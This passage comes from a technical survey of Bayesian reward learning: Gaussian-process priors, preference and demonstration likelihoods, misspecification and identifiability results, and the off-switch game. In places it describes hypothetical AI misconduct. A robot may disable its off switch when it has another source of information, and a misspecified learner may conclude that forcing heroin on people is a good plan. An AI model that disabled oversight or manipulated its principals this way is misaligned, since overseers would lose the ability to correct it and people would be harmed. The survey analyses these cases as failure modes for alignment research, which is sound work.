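$$v(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-k(x^*,X)\,[K+\sigma^2I]^{-1}k(X,x^*).$$

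Here $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the observed situations. Inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so large applications use approximations.

With one exact observation and a prior variance of 1, the formulas reduce to $\mu=\rho y$ and $v=1-\rho^2$, where ρ is the kernel value between the old situation and the new one. For example, suppose the only feature is the length of a report in pages, and the system learns that a five-page report is worth exactly 1 to the principal.

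| Report | Mean, length-scale 1 | Variance, length-scale 1 | Mean, length-scale 3 | Variance, length-scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 pages | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 7 pages | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 8 pages | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 11 pages | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

With a length-scale of one page, the system has almost no information about eight-page reports and gives them a 50% chance of having a positive reward. With a length-scale of three pages, that chance is 78%. The principal supplied the same information in both cases, so the modeller's choice of length-scale determines how far the system generalises from it and how much uncertainty remains as a reason to ask the principal.

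The variances do not depend on the reward observed. If the five-page report had been worth 5, far outside what the prior led the system to expect, the variance columns would be the same. A system with a fixed kernel therefore cannot take a surprising answer as a sign that its other expectations may be wrong too.

### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to give a reward as a number. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a Gaussian process prior with the likelihood

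$$P(x\succ y\mid r)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The formula follows if the principal compares the two rewards after adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each. With noise from a Gumbel distribution instead, the result is the Boltzmann rule for two options. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) still learns a user's utility with Chu and Ghahramani's model.

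The system learns much less from a comparison than from a reward. Suppose the length-scale is one page and the principal, who never makes mistakes, prefers five pages to six. The expected reward rises from zero to 0.35 for five pages and falls to −0.35 for six, but the variance of each falls only from 1 to 0.87. The posterior is no longer Gaussian. Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Benavoli and Azzimonti instead draw samples from it, because the true posterior is lopsided and a symmetric approximation can't capture that.

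Repeated comparisons can make a system overconfident. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a person who compares room temperatures. Each temperature has its own disturbance, such as a draught, so every comparison involving 19°C contains the same error. A model that assumes the errors are independent fits the disturbances as if they were preferences and understates its uncertainty.

Comparisons also leave the overall level of reward open, since adding a constant to every reward changes no answer. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) set the reward of one arbitrary point to zero. Every ordering of the options remains possible, but the probabilities of the orderings change. With a prior variance of 1, the difference in reward between two distant situations normally has variance 2, but it has variance 1 if one of them is the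 fixed point. A system that is free to do nothing could use inaction as the fixed point, but it would still have to ask the principal to compare actions with inaction. Otherwise it could learn which action is best without learning whether any action is worth taking.

### Indifference and conflict

Benavoli and Azzimonti keep the same prior and change the likelihood to allow for other kinds of answer. One model, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, allows for differences too small for a person to notice. The principal states a preference for $x$ over $y$ only if $r(x)>r(y)+\delta$, and reports no noticeable difference if the two rewards are within $\delta$ of each other. Someone may then be unable to tell 19°C from 20°C, or 20°C from 21°C, and still prefer 19°C to 21°C.

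An answer of "no difference" can be very informative because it bounds the gap from both sides. If δ = 0.1 and two situations are three length-scales apart, the gap between their rewards has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. A stated preference reduces this to 0.83, while an answer of "no difference" reduces it to 0.06, though that answer had a prior probability of only 6%. The threshold also gives rewards a unit of measurement, which orderings alone do not.

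Another complication is that a person may have several reward functions at once, such as one for relaxing at home and one for exercising there. If the person adds them up before answering, a single Gaussian process is still enough, because a sum of independent Gaussian processes is a Gaussian process. Otherwise, Benavoli and Azzimonti assume that the person prefers $x$ only if it is better on every one of the $d$ functions:

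$$P(x\succ y)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i(x)-r_i(y)}{\sigma}\right).$$

The probabilities of $x\succ y$ and $y\succ x$ sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the two options conflict. With $d$ reward functions, independent zero-mean priors and negligible noise, two options avoid conflict with probability $2^{1-d}$, which is 1/2 for two reward functions and 1/16 for five. A system with only one reward function would have to treat a conflict as a near tie, in which either option would do, even though each option in a conflict is worse in some respect that matters to the principal.

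### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration shows actions, and the rewards behind them have to come from a model of how the demonstrator plans. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a likelihood close to the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

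Unlike $Q^*$ in the Boltzmann rule, this $Q$ is calculated assuming that the demonstrator keeps choosing with the same randomness after the current step. The log likelihood of the data is the sum of $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ over all observed steps, and its gradient can be used for optimisation.

The method represents the reward function by its values $u$ at a limited number of *inducing points*, and fills in the reward everywhere else with the Gaussian process's posterior mean given $u$. It then searches for the values $u$ and kernel settings θ that maximise

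$$\log P(D\mid r)-\tfrac12u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K|+\log P(\theta),$$

up to a constant, where $K$ now holds the kernel values between the inducing points. The first term rewards agreement with the demonstrations. The second penalises reward functions that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely, and the third penalises kernels that would allow almost anything. In simulated worlds with nonlinear rewards, the method did better than earlier ones that assumed linear rewards.

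Levine and colleagues' method outputs one reward function and one kernel. They set the variance around the interpolated rewards to zero to make the calculation tractable, so a system that uses its uncertainty about the reward to decide when to defer would need a different approximation.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) instead treats each observed action as preferred to the alternatives in that state, and applies Chu and Ghahramani's likelihood to the difference between the $Q$-values of the observed action and each alternative. For a fixed policy, $Q$ is linear in the rewards, so each of these preferences works like a comparison between two weighted sums of rewards.

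### What the kernel rules out

The linear kernel, $k(x,x')=\sum_i x_ix'_i$, gives probability only to reward functions of the form $r(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$. If report length is the only feature, reward is proportional to length, so no principal can like medium-length reports best. One exact observation then determines the whole reward function. If a five-page report is worth 1, an eight-page report is worth 1.6 with zero variance, whereas the squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of one page left the variance at almost 1. A system that wrongly assumes linear rewards can therefore be certain about situations far from anything it has observed.

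Adding features can make a linear model expressive enough, but someone has to think of them. In Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf game, the principal may rank eight targets in any order. A linear reward needs several features, such as the distance to each target, to represent every ranking, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

The squared-exponential kernel has much wider support. For any continuous reward function on a closed and bounded region, it gives positive probability to functions arbitrarily close to that one. But some of those probabilities are extremely small. For two situations a tenth of a length-scale apart, the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a drop of 2 between them is a 20-standard-deviation event.

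Hard limits require sudden drops in reward. Suppose a principal's funder rejects any report longer than five pages, and the system learns that five pages are worth 1 and six pages −10. With a length-scale of one page and a prior variance of 1, it estimates that a four-page report is worth 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.74. The kernel makes a sudden drop so improbable that the system infers a long slope instead, and predicts higher rewards for shorter reports it has no data on. It would then confidently deliver four pages, although the principal may have wanted all five. Further observations would correct the estimate, but only near the lengths they cover.

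A demonstrator is unlikely to supply data from regions of low reward, because people who respect a prohibition avoid what it forbids. Lee, Choi and Oh observe that most IRL methods lack information about these regions, and they add demonstrations of what not to do.

Levine and colleagues change the kernel instead. They pass each feature through an S-shaped function,

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-c)/b}},$$

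before computing distances. With the centre $c$ at 5.5 pages and the width $b$ at 0.1, five and six pages end up 0.99 apart, while six and eight pages are less than 0.01 apart. Rewards can now change abruptly at the limit and stay nearly constant on either side. The system learns $c$ and $b$ from the data, although the search easily gets stuck when $b$ is small and $c$ is in the wrong place, so Levine and colleagues restart it several times. The modeller still has to expect a threshold, and this kernel provides one per feature.

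Even then, every reward in a Gaussian process is finite, so a prohibition becomes a large penalty that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

### Learning the kernel's settings

The prior variance of 1 was part of the problem in the four-page example, because it made a reward of −10 almost impossible. If the system instead chooses the variance that best fits its two observations, it gets 89. The estimate for four pages is still 4.5, but its standard deviation rises from 0.74 to 7.0, so the system at least treats the estimate as highly uncertain.

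Chu and Ghahramani choose kernel settings in this way, by maximising the probability of the data. They note that a full Bayesian treatment would average over all settings, but that this can take too much computation. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) puts a gamma prior on the inverse of the variance. Averaging over the variance turns the Gaussian distribution of each reward into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. With a gamma distribution of shape 2 and mean 1, a reward below −10 has a prior probability of about 1 in 3,600, compared with 8 in $10^{24}$ when the variance is fixed at 1.

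An unknown variance or length-scale becomes a second level when several principals share it. Suppose the length-scale for report length is either one page or three, with equal probability, and is the same for everyone. The system learns that one principal values five-page and eight-page reports at 1 each. Such similar values are more likely under the longer length-scale, so its odds rise by a factor of 1.8. After five principals like this, the probability of the longer length-scale is 0.95. When a sixth principal values a five-page report at 1, the system expects an eight-page report to be worth 0.58, compared with 0.31 if this principal had been the first. An earlier principal who valued the two reports at 1 and −1 would instead have divided the odds by 3.7, offsetting about two of the others.

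In this example, the system has learned how far to generalise but nothing about whether people like long reports. The same shift would occur if the five principals had valued both reports at −1.

Levine and colleagues also need a prior on the settings because their objective can otherwise grow without limit as all the rewards and feature weights shrink to zero. Their prior prevents this and favours kernels in which few features matter.

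### Priors shared across people

To learn what people tend to like, the system has to share the mean as well. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Collaborative Ordinal Regression*, give all users' reward functions one Gaussian process prior whose mean $h$ and covariance matrix $K$ over a list of items are both unknown. The second-order prior is a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution,

$$K\sim\mathcal{IW}(\tau,K_0),\qquad h\mid K\sim\mathcal N(h_0,K/\pi),$$

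in which π and τ act as numbers of imaginary earlier users. After $m$ real users with estimated reward functions $\hat f_j$, the new mean is

$$\hat h=\frac{\pi h_0+\sum_j\hat f_j}{\pi+m}.$$

Suppose $h_0=0$, $K_0=1$ and π = τ = 2, and eight principals each value a five-page report at exactly 1. The prior mean for the ninth principal rises from 0 to 0.8, and the update for $K$ reduces the variance from 1 to 0.36. The probability that the ninth principal gives five-page reports a positive reward rises from 0.5 to 0.91, much as in the nine-principals example. Because this is empirical Bayes, the ninth principal's prior does not include the remaining uncertainty about the population.

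The covariance matrix can record where people disagree. In Yu and colleagues' toy example, people agree about very good and very bad items but differ widely about those in between. After four ratings from a new person, an ordinary kernel gives all the items similar variances, while the learned covariance gives larger variances to the items in between. A system using the learned covariance would therefore be most uncertain about the items on which people differ.

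*Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization* (Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, 2009) applies the same second-order prior to pairwise comparisons of sounds, and uses the distribution fitted to the other listeners as the prior for each new one. Both models learn a covariance for a fixed list of items. For an item outside the list, Yu and colleagues must use an ordinary kernel chosen in advance.

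Every population in these models is Gaussian, so it has a single peak. If half of all principals value short reports at 1 and the other half at −1, the best-fitting Gaussian puts 38% of them between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are none. Unlike a mixture with too few types, the Gaussian still allows both values, so the system will learn a principal's true value given enough evidence from that principal.

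Simpson and Gurevych give the differences between people more structure. The reward of item $x$ for user $j$ is

$$r_j(x)=t(x)+\sum_{c=1}^{C}w_{c,j}\,v_c(x).$$

The consensus $t$ and the components $v_c$ are Gaussian processes that all users share, and each user has their own weights $w_{c,j}$. For books, one component might be a ranking of science-fiction novels, and a user's weight on it would be how much they agree with that ranking. Simpson and Gurevych point out that separate clusters of users cannot share information about tastes that overlap only partly, as when two people like the same genre of music and disagree about the rest. In this model, those two people have similar weights on one component and different weights on others. But choosing $C$ limits the model much as fixing the number of types does, because users can depart from the consensus in only $C$ independent ways.

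*Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2012) had used a similar sum without the consensus term. When the model has no information about users, such as their age, their weights have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero. A newcomer's weights are then as likely to be positive as negative, so the model gives probability 0.5 to either answer in the newcomer's first comparison, even if all earlier users gave the same one. The model does learn from earlier users how answers to different comparisons are related. If those who wanted short reports also wanted plain language, a newcomer's request for a short report makes a preference for plain language more likely. When information about users is available, the model can make the weights depend on it, and a newcomer who resembles earlier users then starts with predictions close to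 theirs.

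## What more data cannot correct: theorems on support, identifiability and wrong models of choice

All these priors let a system learn more about its principals as it observes more of their choices. But some errors persist however much it observes, because the prior may exclude the true reward function, several reward functions may predict the same choices, or the system may be wrong about how people choose.

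### Reward functions that the prior excludes

If a reward function has a prior probability of zero, its probability under Bayes' rule stays at zero whatever the principal does. The same holds for a second-order prior if every population it allows gives that reward function a probability of zero, because the marginal prior then does too.

Suppose a system's prior includes only types A and B from the earlier examples, with β = 2. The principal actually has a mild preference for short reports and asks for one 60% of the time. What the system comes to believe depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of each hypothesis from the truth,

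$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P_0(x)\log\frac{P_0(x)}{P(x)},$$

where $P_0$ is the true distribution of choices and $P$ is the distribution under the hypothesis. A low divergence means that the hypothesis predicts the choices well. The divergence is 0.25 for type A and 0.65 for type B, so each request adds 0.40 on average to the log odds on type A. After 100 requests, 60 of them short, those odds have grown by a factor of $e^{40}$. The system is now practically certain that a short report is worth one unit more to this principal than a long one, when the true difference is 0.2. Type A principals ask for short reports 88% of the time, so 60% is a poor match, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

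Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a posterior under a misspecified model concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, including Dirichlet mixtures, and shows that the speed of convergence depends on how complex the model is and how much prior probability lies near the best hypothesis. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin's *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which the posterior needs further conditions to converge. If two hypotheses tie for the lowest divergence, which one the posterior favors depends on chance, as with the indifferent principal discussed earlier.

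Some wrong assumptions do no harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model with Gaussian errors can still recover the right curve when the real errors are not Gaussian. But the hypothesis that predicts best may still lead to bad decisions. A system with the linear kernel can predict choices between short reports well and still be confidently wrong about long ones. A robot with such false confidence may have no reason to defer when a human objects.

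### Why wide support is not enough

When reward functions vary continuously, even a good prior gives each one a probability of zero. The usual requirement is therefore that the prior give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, which means that the truth lies in the prior's topological support. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* cites the result that, when there are finitely many possible observations, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when the truth lies in this support. With infinitely many possible observations, this condition may not be enough for convergence.

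Two populations can be neighbours even when they are easy to tell apart from data. Suppose principals' weights on brevity are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A population of 1,000 equally common types, with weights 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on, is very close to this one, because the share of people below any given weight differs by at most 0.05 percentage points. But if the system can observe weights exactly, the first principal will almost certainly have a weight that none of the 1,000 types has. That one observation rules out the second population, whose KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Every draw from a Dirichlet process has the same defect, which is why full support did not guarantee learning in Linero's example.

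Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 uses KL divergence to define the neighbourhoods instead. The posterior converges if, for every positive threshold, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below that threshold, and if enough data can distinguish the truth from hypotheses outside its neighbourhood. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) contrasts this with Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949, under which the posterior converges for every truth except a set that has prior probability zero. Only someone who fully believes the prior can ignore that set, because it may be enormous in models with infinitely many parameters. David Freedman showed that, in a topological sense, the combinations of truth and prior that lead to convergence are rare in such models.

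Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kleijn's counterexample, observations come from an interval of known width and unknown location. Any two locations have infinite divergence, but the posterior still converges to the true one. The theorem also guarantees convergence only in the fairly weak sense in which the 1,000 types were close to the even spread. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) examines the one known case, constructed by Andrew Barron, in which a prior meets the condition but the posterior fails to converge in a stronger sense.

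These difficulties do not arise when people make Boltzmann-rational choices from a finite menu. Every option has positive probability under every reward function, and a small change in the rewards changes those probabilities only slightly. Topological support is therefore enough for the system to learn how often people choose each option, though it may not learn why they choose it.

### Reward functions that predict the same choices

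Suppose a caterer's surprise lunch is equally likely to be fish or meat. Fish-lovers value fish at 1 and meat at −1, and meat-lovers the reverse. The surprise lunch is worth 0 to both groups, so both choose it over other lunches equally often. A system that starts with a uniform prior on the share of fish-lovers can watch a thousand principals make this choice and still have exactly the same uniform distribution. In the nine-principals example, by contrast, observing eight principals was enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

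Now the caterer switches to 90% fish. The lunch is worth 0.8 to a fish-lover and −0.8 to a meat-lover. A system that started with a probability of 0.9 for fish-lovers orders it, but one that started with 0.1 does not. The thousand earlier principals don't change either decision.

To put this generally, divide the reward function into a part ψ that affects the observed choices and a part λ that does not. Then

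$$p(\psi,\lambda\mid D)=p(\psi\mid D)\,p(\lambda\mid\psi).$$

The data change only the first factor. The second always keeps its prior form, and the same holds one level up, for beliefs about how λ varies across a population with a given ψ. The system's overall belief about λ can still change if the prior links λ to ψ. For example, if the modeller assumed that people who like fish tend to want short reports, the system would treat requests for short reports as evidence about what the user wants for lunch. The system could appear to be learning about lunch preferences, but no amount of this data would test the assumed link.

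Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity there is. Two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by some combination of two changes. One is to move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, as between the fish-lover and the meat-lover. The other is *potential shaping*,

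$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where Φ can give each state any value at all. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the one at the starting state, which the principal cannot affect.

Neither change matters if the system uses the reward function in the environment where it learned that function, because both preserve the ranking of all policies. The system can learn less from a perfectly optimal demonstrator than from a Boltzmann-rational one, whose mistakes show which errors the principal considers minor. From optimal demonstrations, it can recover the best policies but usually not the ranking of the others.

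Skalse and Abate prove that the reward functions that fit the data can disagree as much as any two reward functions can in a new environment, even when the change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor is tiny. Suppose the principal discounts at 0.90 and the system plans at 0.91. Potential shaping at 0.90 is the same as shaping at 0.91 plus an extra reward of −0.01Φ(s′). The shaping at 0.91 does not change which policies are optimal, but the extra reward can, and it can be arbitrarily large because the data do not limit Φ. A prior that makes very large rewards improbable does limit Φ, so a Bayesian learner depends on its prior for protection.

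Different kinds of data can help. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. In the catering example, a few choices involving a second caterer with different proportions would separate fish-lovers from meat-lovers. The number of choices per person can also matter. If each principal makes only one request and half ask for short reports, we can't tell whether the population is evenly divided or everyone is indifferent.

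### Preferences and biases

Watching the principal in more environments does not resolve a further ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The *planner* $p$ turns the reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi=p(R)$, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows π completely still has to divide it into $p$ and $R$. With no restriction on the planner, every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy:

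- a planner that follows π whatever the rewards, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit a person's behavior, so does the pair $(-p,-R)$, in which the person wants the opposite and always plans badly. For example, someone who keeps asking for short reports may like them, or may like long ones and reliably ask for the wrong thing.

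The Bayesian version of the problem is that the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until someone supplies a prior over planners. Suppose a system gives 0.95 to a Boltzmann-rational planner and 0.05 to its negative, and independently gives 0.1 to type A. The principal then makes ten thousand requests, 88% of them for short reports. Only a rational type A (prior 0.095) and an anti-rational type B (prior 0.045) fit. The system ends up 68% sure that the principal likes short reports, and another ten thousand requests like these would leave it there.

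Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra instructions turn a program for any pair that fits into a program for a degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

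This second step is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann state its conclusion as a conjecture. One objection is that human behaviour is also complex, so the simplest way to generate the policy may still be a complex pair that contains real preferences and real biases. Similar reasoning might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, since one could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but few people accept that conclusion.

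The objection has some force against the claim about degenerate pairs. It does little about the negated pair, since a program that maximises a table of rewards is about as long as one that minimises the same table with the signs reversed. Assuming that people aren't systematically anti-rational would rule out the negated pair. This is reasonable, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which observation alone cannot supply. They think people often agree about what others want because they share such assumptions.

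Another reply is that in an assistance game the person is trying to inform the machine, and can simply object. Armstrong answers this in his 2020 essay *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Suppose people normally refuse heroin but ask for more once someone has given it to them. A machine that assumes they know their own reward function must find one that explains both behaviors, such as a reward for heroin that applies only after someone has forced it on them, which makes forcing it on them look like a good plan. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agrees that updating over all reward functions under an assumption of rationality is "probably unsafe", but defends the narrower claim that a machine playing an assistance game optimally will not manipulate what it learns relative to the game's own prior. This is compatible with Armstrong's point,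 because the prior and the rule for updating it may be wrong.

### Errors that all principals share

Pooling data averages out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it does not correct a bias that everyone shares and the system's model of choice omits. Suppose every principal is type B but favours whichever option is listed first, as if its position added two units to its value, and the short report is always listed first. Each principal then asks for the short report with probability 0.88, the same probability that the system's model assigns to type A.

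Suppose the system starts with a uniform prior on the share of type A and observes one request from each of 100 principals, 88 of whom ask for short reports. It now gives the next principal a probability of 0.96 of being type A, although nobody is. If this person asks for a long report despite the effect of the list, the probability falls only to 0.76. A system that had learned nothing from the other principals would have lowered it from 0.5 to 0.12. Pooling the requests has made the error worse, and more principals would add to it. Varying the order of the list would expose the bias, but only to a system that takes order into account.

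Other biases can mislead a system in similar ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made rewards easier to infer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines cases where people could not consider some of the options the robot assumes they had. A robot that doesn't realise a shopper had no way to judge a cheaper product on its merits concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice ranks last under their true reward function among the options the robot assumes they had, and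 the robot updates towards the opposite of what they want.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about how accurate the model of choice has to be. The discouraging result is that, when actions are continuous, for any data set there is a possible human whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed ones, but for whom the most likely reward function is badly wrong. They construct this human by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider this kind of error unlikely in practice.

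The encouraging result assumes *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that raising the reward of an option never makes people less inclined to choose it, and that the data always discriminate between nearby rewards. The expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\times\mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true choices}\,\|\,\text{assumed choices})\big],$$

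where the average is over the situations the person encounters and $c$ measures how sharply the data discriminate. Improving the model of choice therefore lowers the bound on the error in the rewards. The list example behaves well in this respect: if coming first were worth only 0.1 units, the inferred value of the short report would be wrong by just 0.1.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that a learner assuming Boltzmann rationality recovers the full ranking of policies only if its sole error is in β. It can still find the best policies whenever people choose the best action more often than any other. This requirement is much weaker, but the list example violates it. If the learner assumes that people act optimally, no error is safe. Their companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild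 errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward function.

The two sets of results differ partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that reward functions can be close by this measure and still lead to very different behaviour, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, but report that small modelling errors caused only small reward errors in their tests with simulated biases and real demonstrations. Their bound is more relevant to a designer who can check its assumptions and will use the learned rewards in the same environment. The worst cases that Skalse and Abate describe are harder to dismiss if the rewards will be used in new environments.

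A system can look for a missing hypothesis by estimating β along with the reward function. If the prior contains only types A and B, the best fit for the principal who asks for short reports 60% of the time is type A with β = 0.41. This fit makes 100 requests in that proportion about 100 billion times more probable than type A with β = 2 does. When other principals have values near 2, such a low estimate suggests either that this person is unusually careless or that the list of reward functions is incomplete. If a principal wants short reports for colleagues and long ones for clients, equally often, and the system does not record the audience, the estimate of β falls towards zero. The system then treats the requests as uninformative instead of becoming certain of the wrong type.

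But this check can only detect a poor fit. In the list example, type A with β = 2 fits the data perfectly, so the estimate gives no warning.

### Guarantees for learning over many rounds

The repeated assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoids several of these limits. The assistant has no model of how the human chooses and no prior over preferences, so the true preferences cannot fall outside its prior's support. In each round, it responds to the human's action and then sees the reward, but not what other responses would have earned. The human's preferences can change, for instance as repeated draws from an unknown population.

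The measure of success is *assistance regret*,

$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the preference in round $t$, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ are the human's and the assistant's policies, and α is the guaranteed fraction, 1 − 1/e. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so reducing the average shortfall tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code in which the human can spell out a new policy for the assistant, regret grows like $\sqrt T$, and 100 times as many rounds are enough.

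The 63% ceiling comes from the maximum coverage problem. When the human has $M$ possible signals, the assistant can have at most $M$ different responses, and each response suits only some preferences. It is computationally hard to choose the $M$ responses that together suit the most preferences, or even to guarantee more than 63% of the best result.

The guarantee also requires that people's preferences not change in response to what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a game in which the assistant has to name the human's preference, and the human has one signal fewer than there are preferences. An adversary that chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can limit the players to an average of 0.5 per round. With five preferences, some fixed pair of policies would have earned at least 0.8, so the guarantee of 63% of that would require more than 0.5.

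The result is also hard to apply to a series of different people. The human in this game follows a specific algorithm, which calculates each round's policy from all the earlier preferences and rarely changes the policy, so that the assistant can keep up. Each new principal would therefore have to know what all the previous ones wanted. The assistant learns which response to give to each signal but never forms a distribution over what people want, so it has no measure of its uncertainty to use in deciding when to defer.

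## Proofs that uncertainty produces deference, and how the prior sets its strength

A system with a probability distribution over its principal's preferences can calculate how much it would gain by letting the principal decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) did this for a very small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game*, and proved that a robot unsure of what a rational human wants gains by leaving its off switch working. The size of the gain depends on the robot's belief, and therefore on its prior.

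### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth zero.

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
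|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead. The incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}.$$

A rational human lets the action go ahead whenever $U$ is at least zero, so waiting earns $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$ and

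$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\}.$$

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot's belief gives some probability to $U>0$ and some to $U<0$, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best, which is Theorem 1 of the paper. When the expected value of the action is positive, Δ is $\mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]$, the expected size of the harm the human would prevent. When the expected value is negative, Δ is the expected benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off.

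Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot learns the sign of $U$ from the human's choice, which is all it needs to know. Ramachandran and Amir's result that only the mean reward matters does not apply here, because it assumes a system that cannot learn more.

The human's choice has to depend on $U$ for this to work. If lightning switched off waiting robots with a fixed probability, waiting would earn some fraction of $\mathbb E[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of $U$ also gains nothing by waiting for a rational human, and loses by waiting for one who might make a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for the result: calibrated uncertainty, an informative human, and no other source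 of the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out the third. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs there and then decide.

### The shape of the belief

For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a rational human,

$$\Delta=\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)-|\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma),$$

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution function. Δ rises with σ and falls as μ moves away from zero in either direction. It is tempting to conclude that a robot's variance measures its willingness to defer. But the four beliefs below all have mean 1 and variance 1, up to rounding.

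| Belief about $U$ | Chance of harm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 0% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 16% | 0.083 |
| −3.36 with probability 5%, otherwise 1.23 | 5% | 0.168 |
| −1.41 with probability 15%, otherwise 1.41 | 15% | 0.207 |

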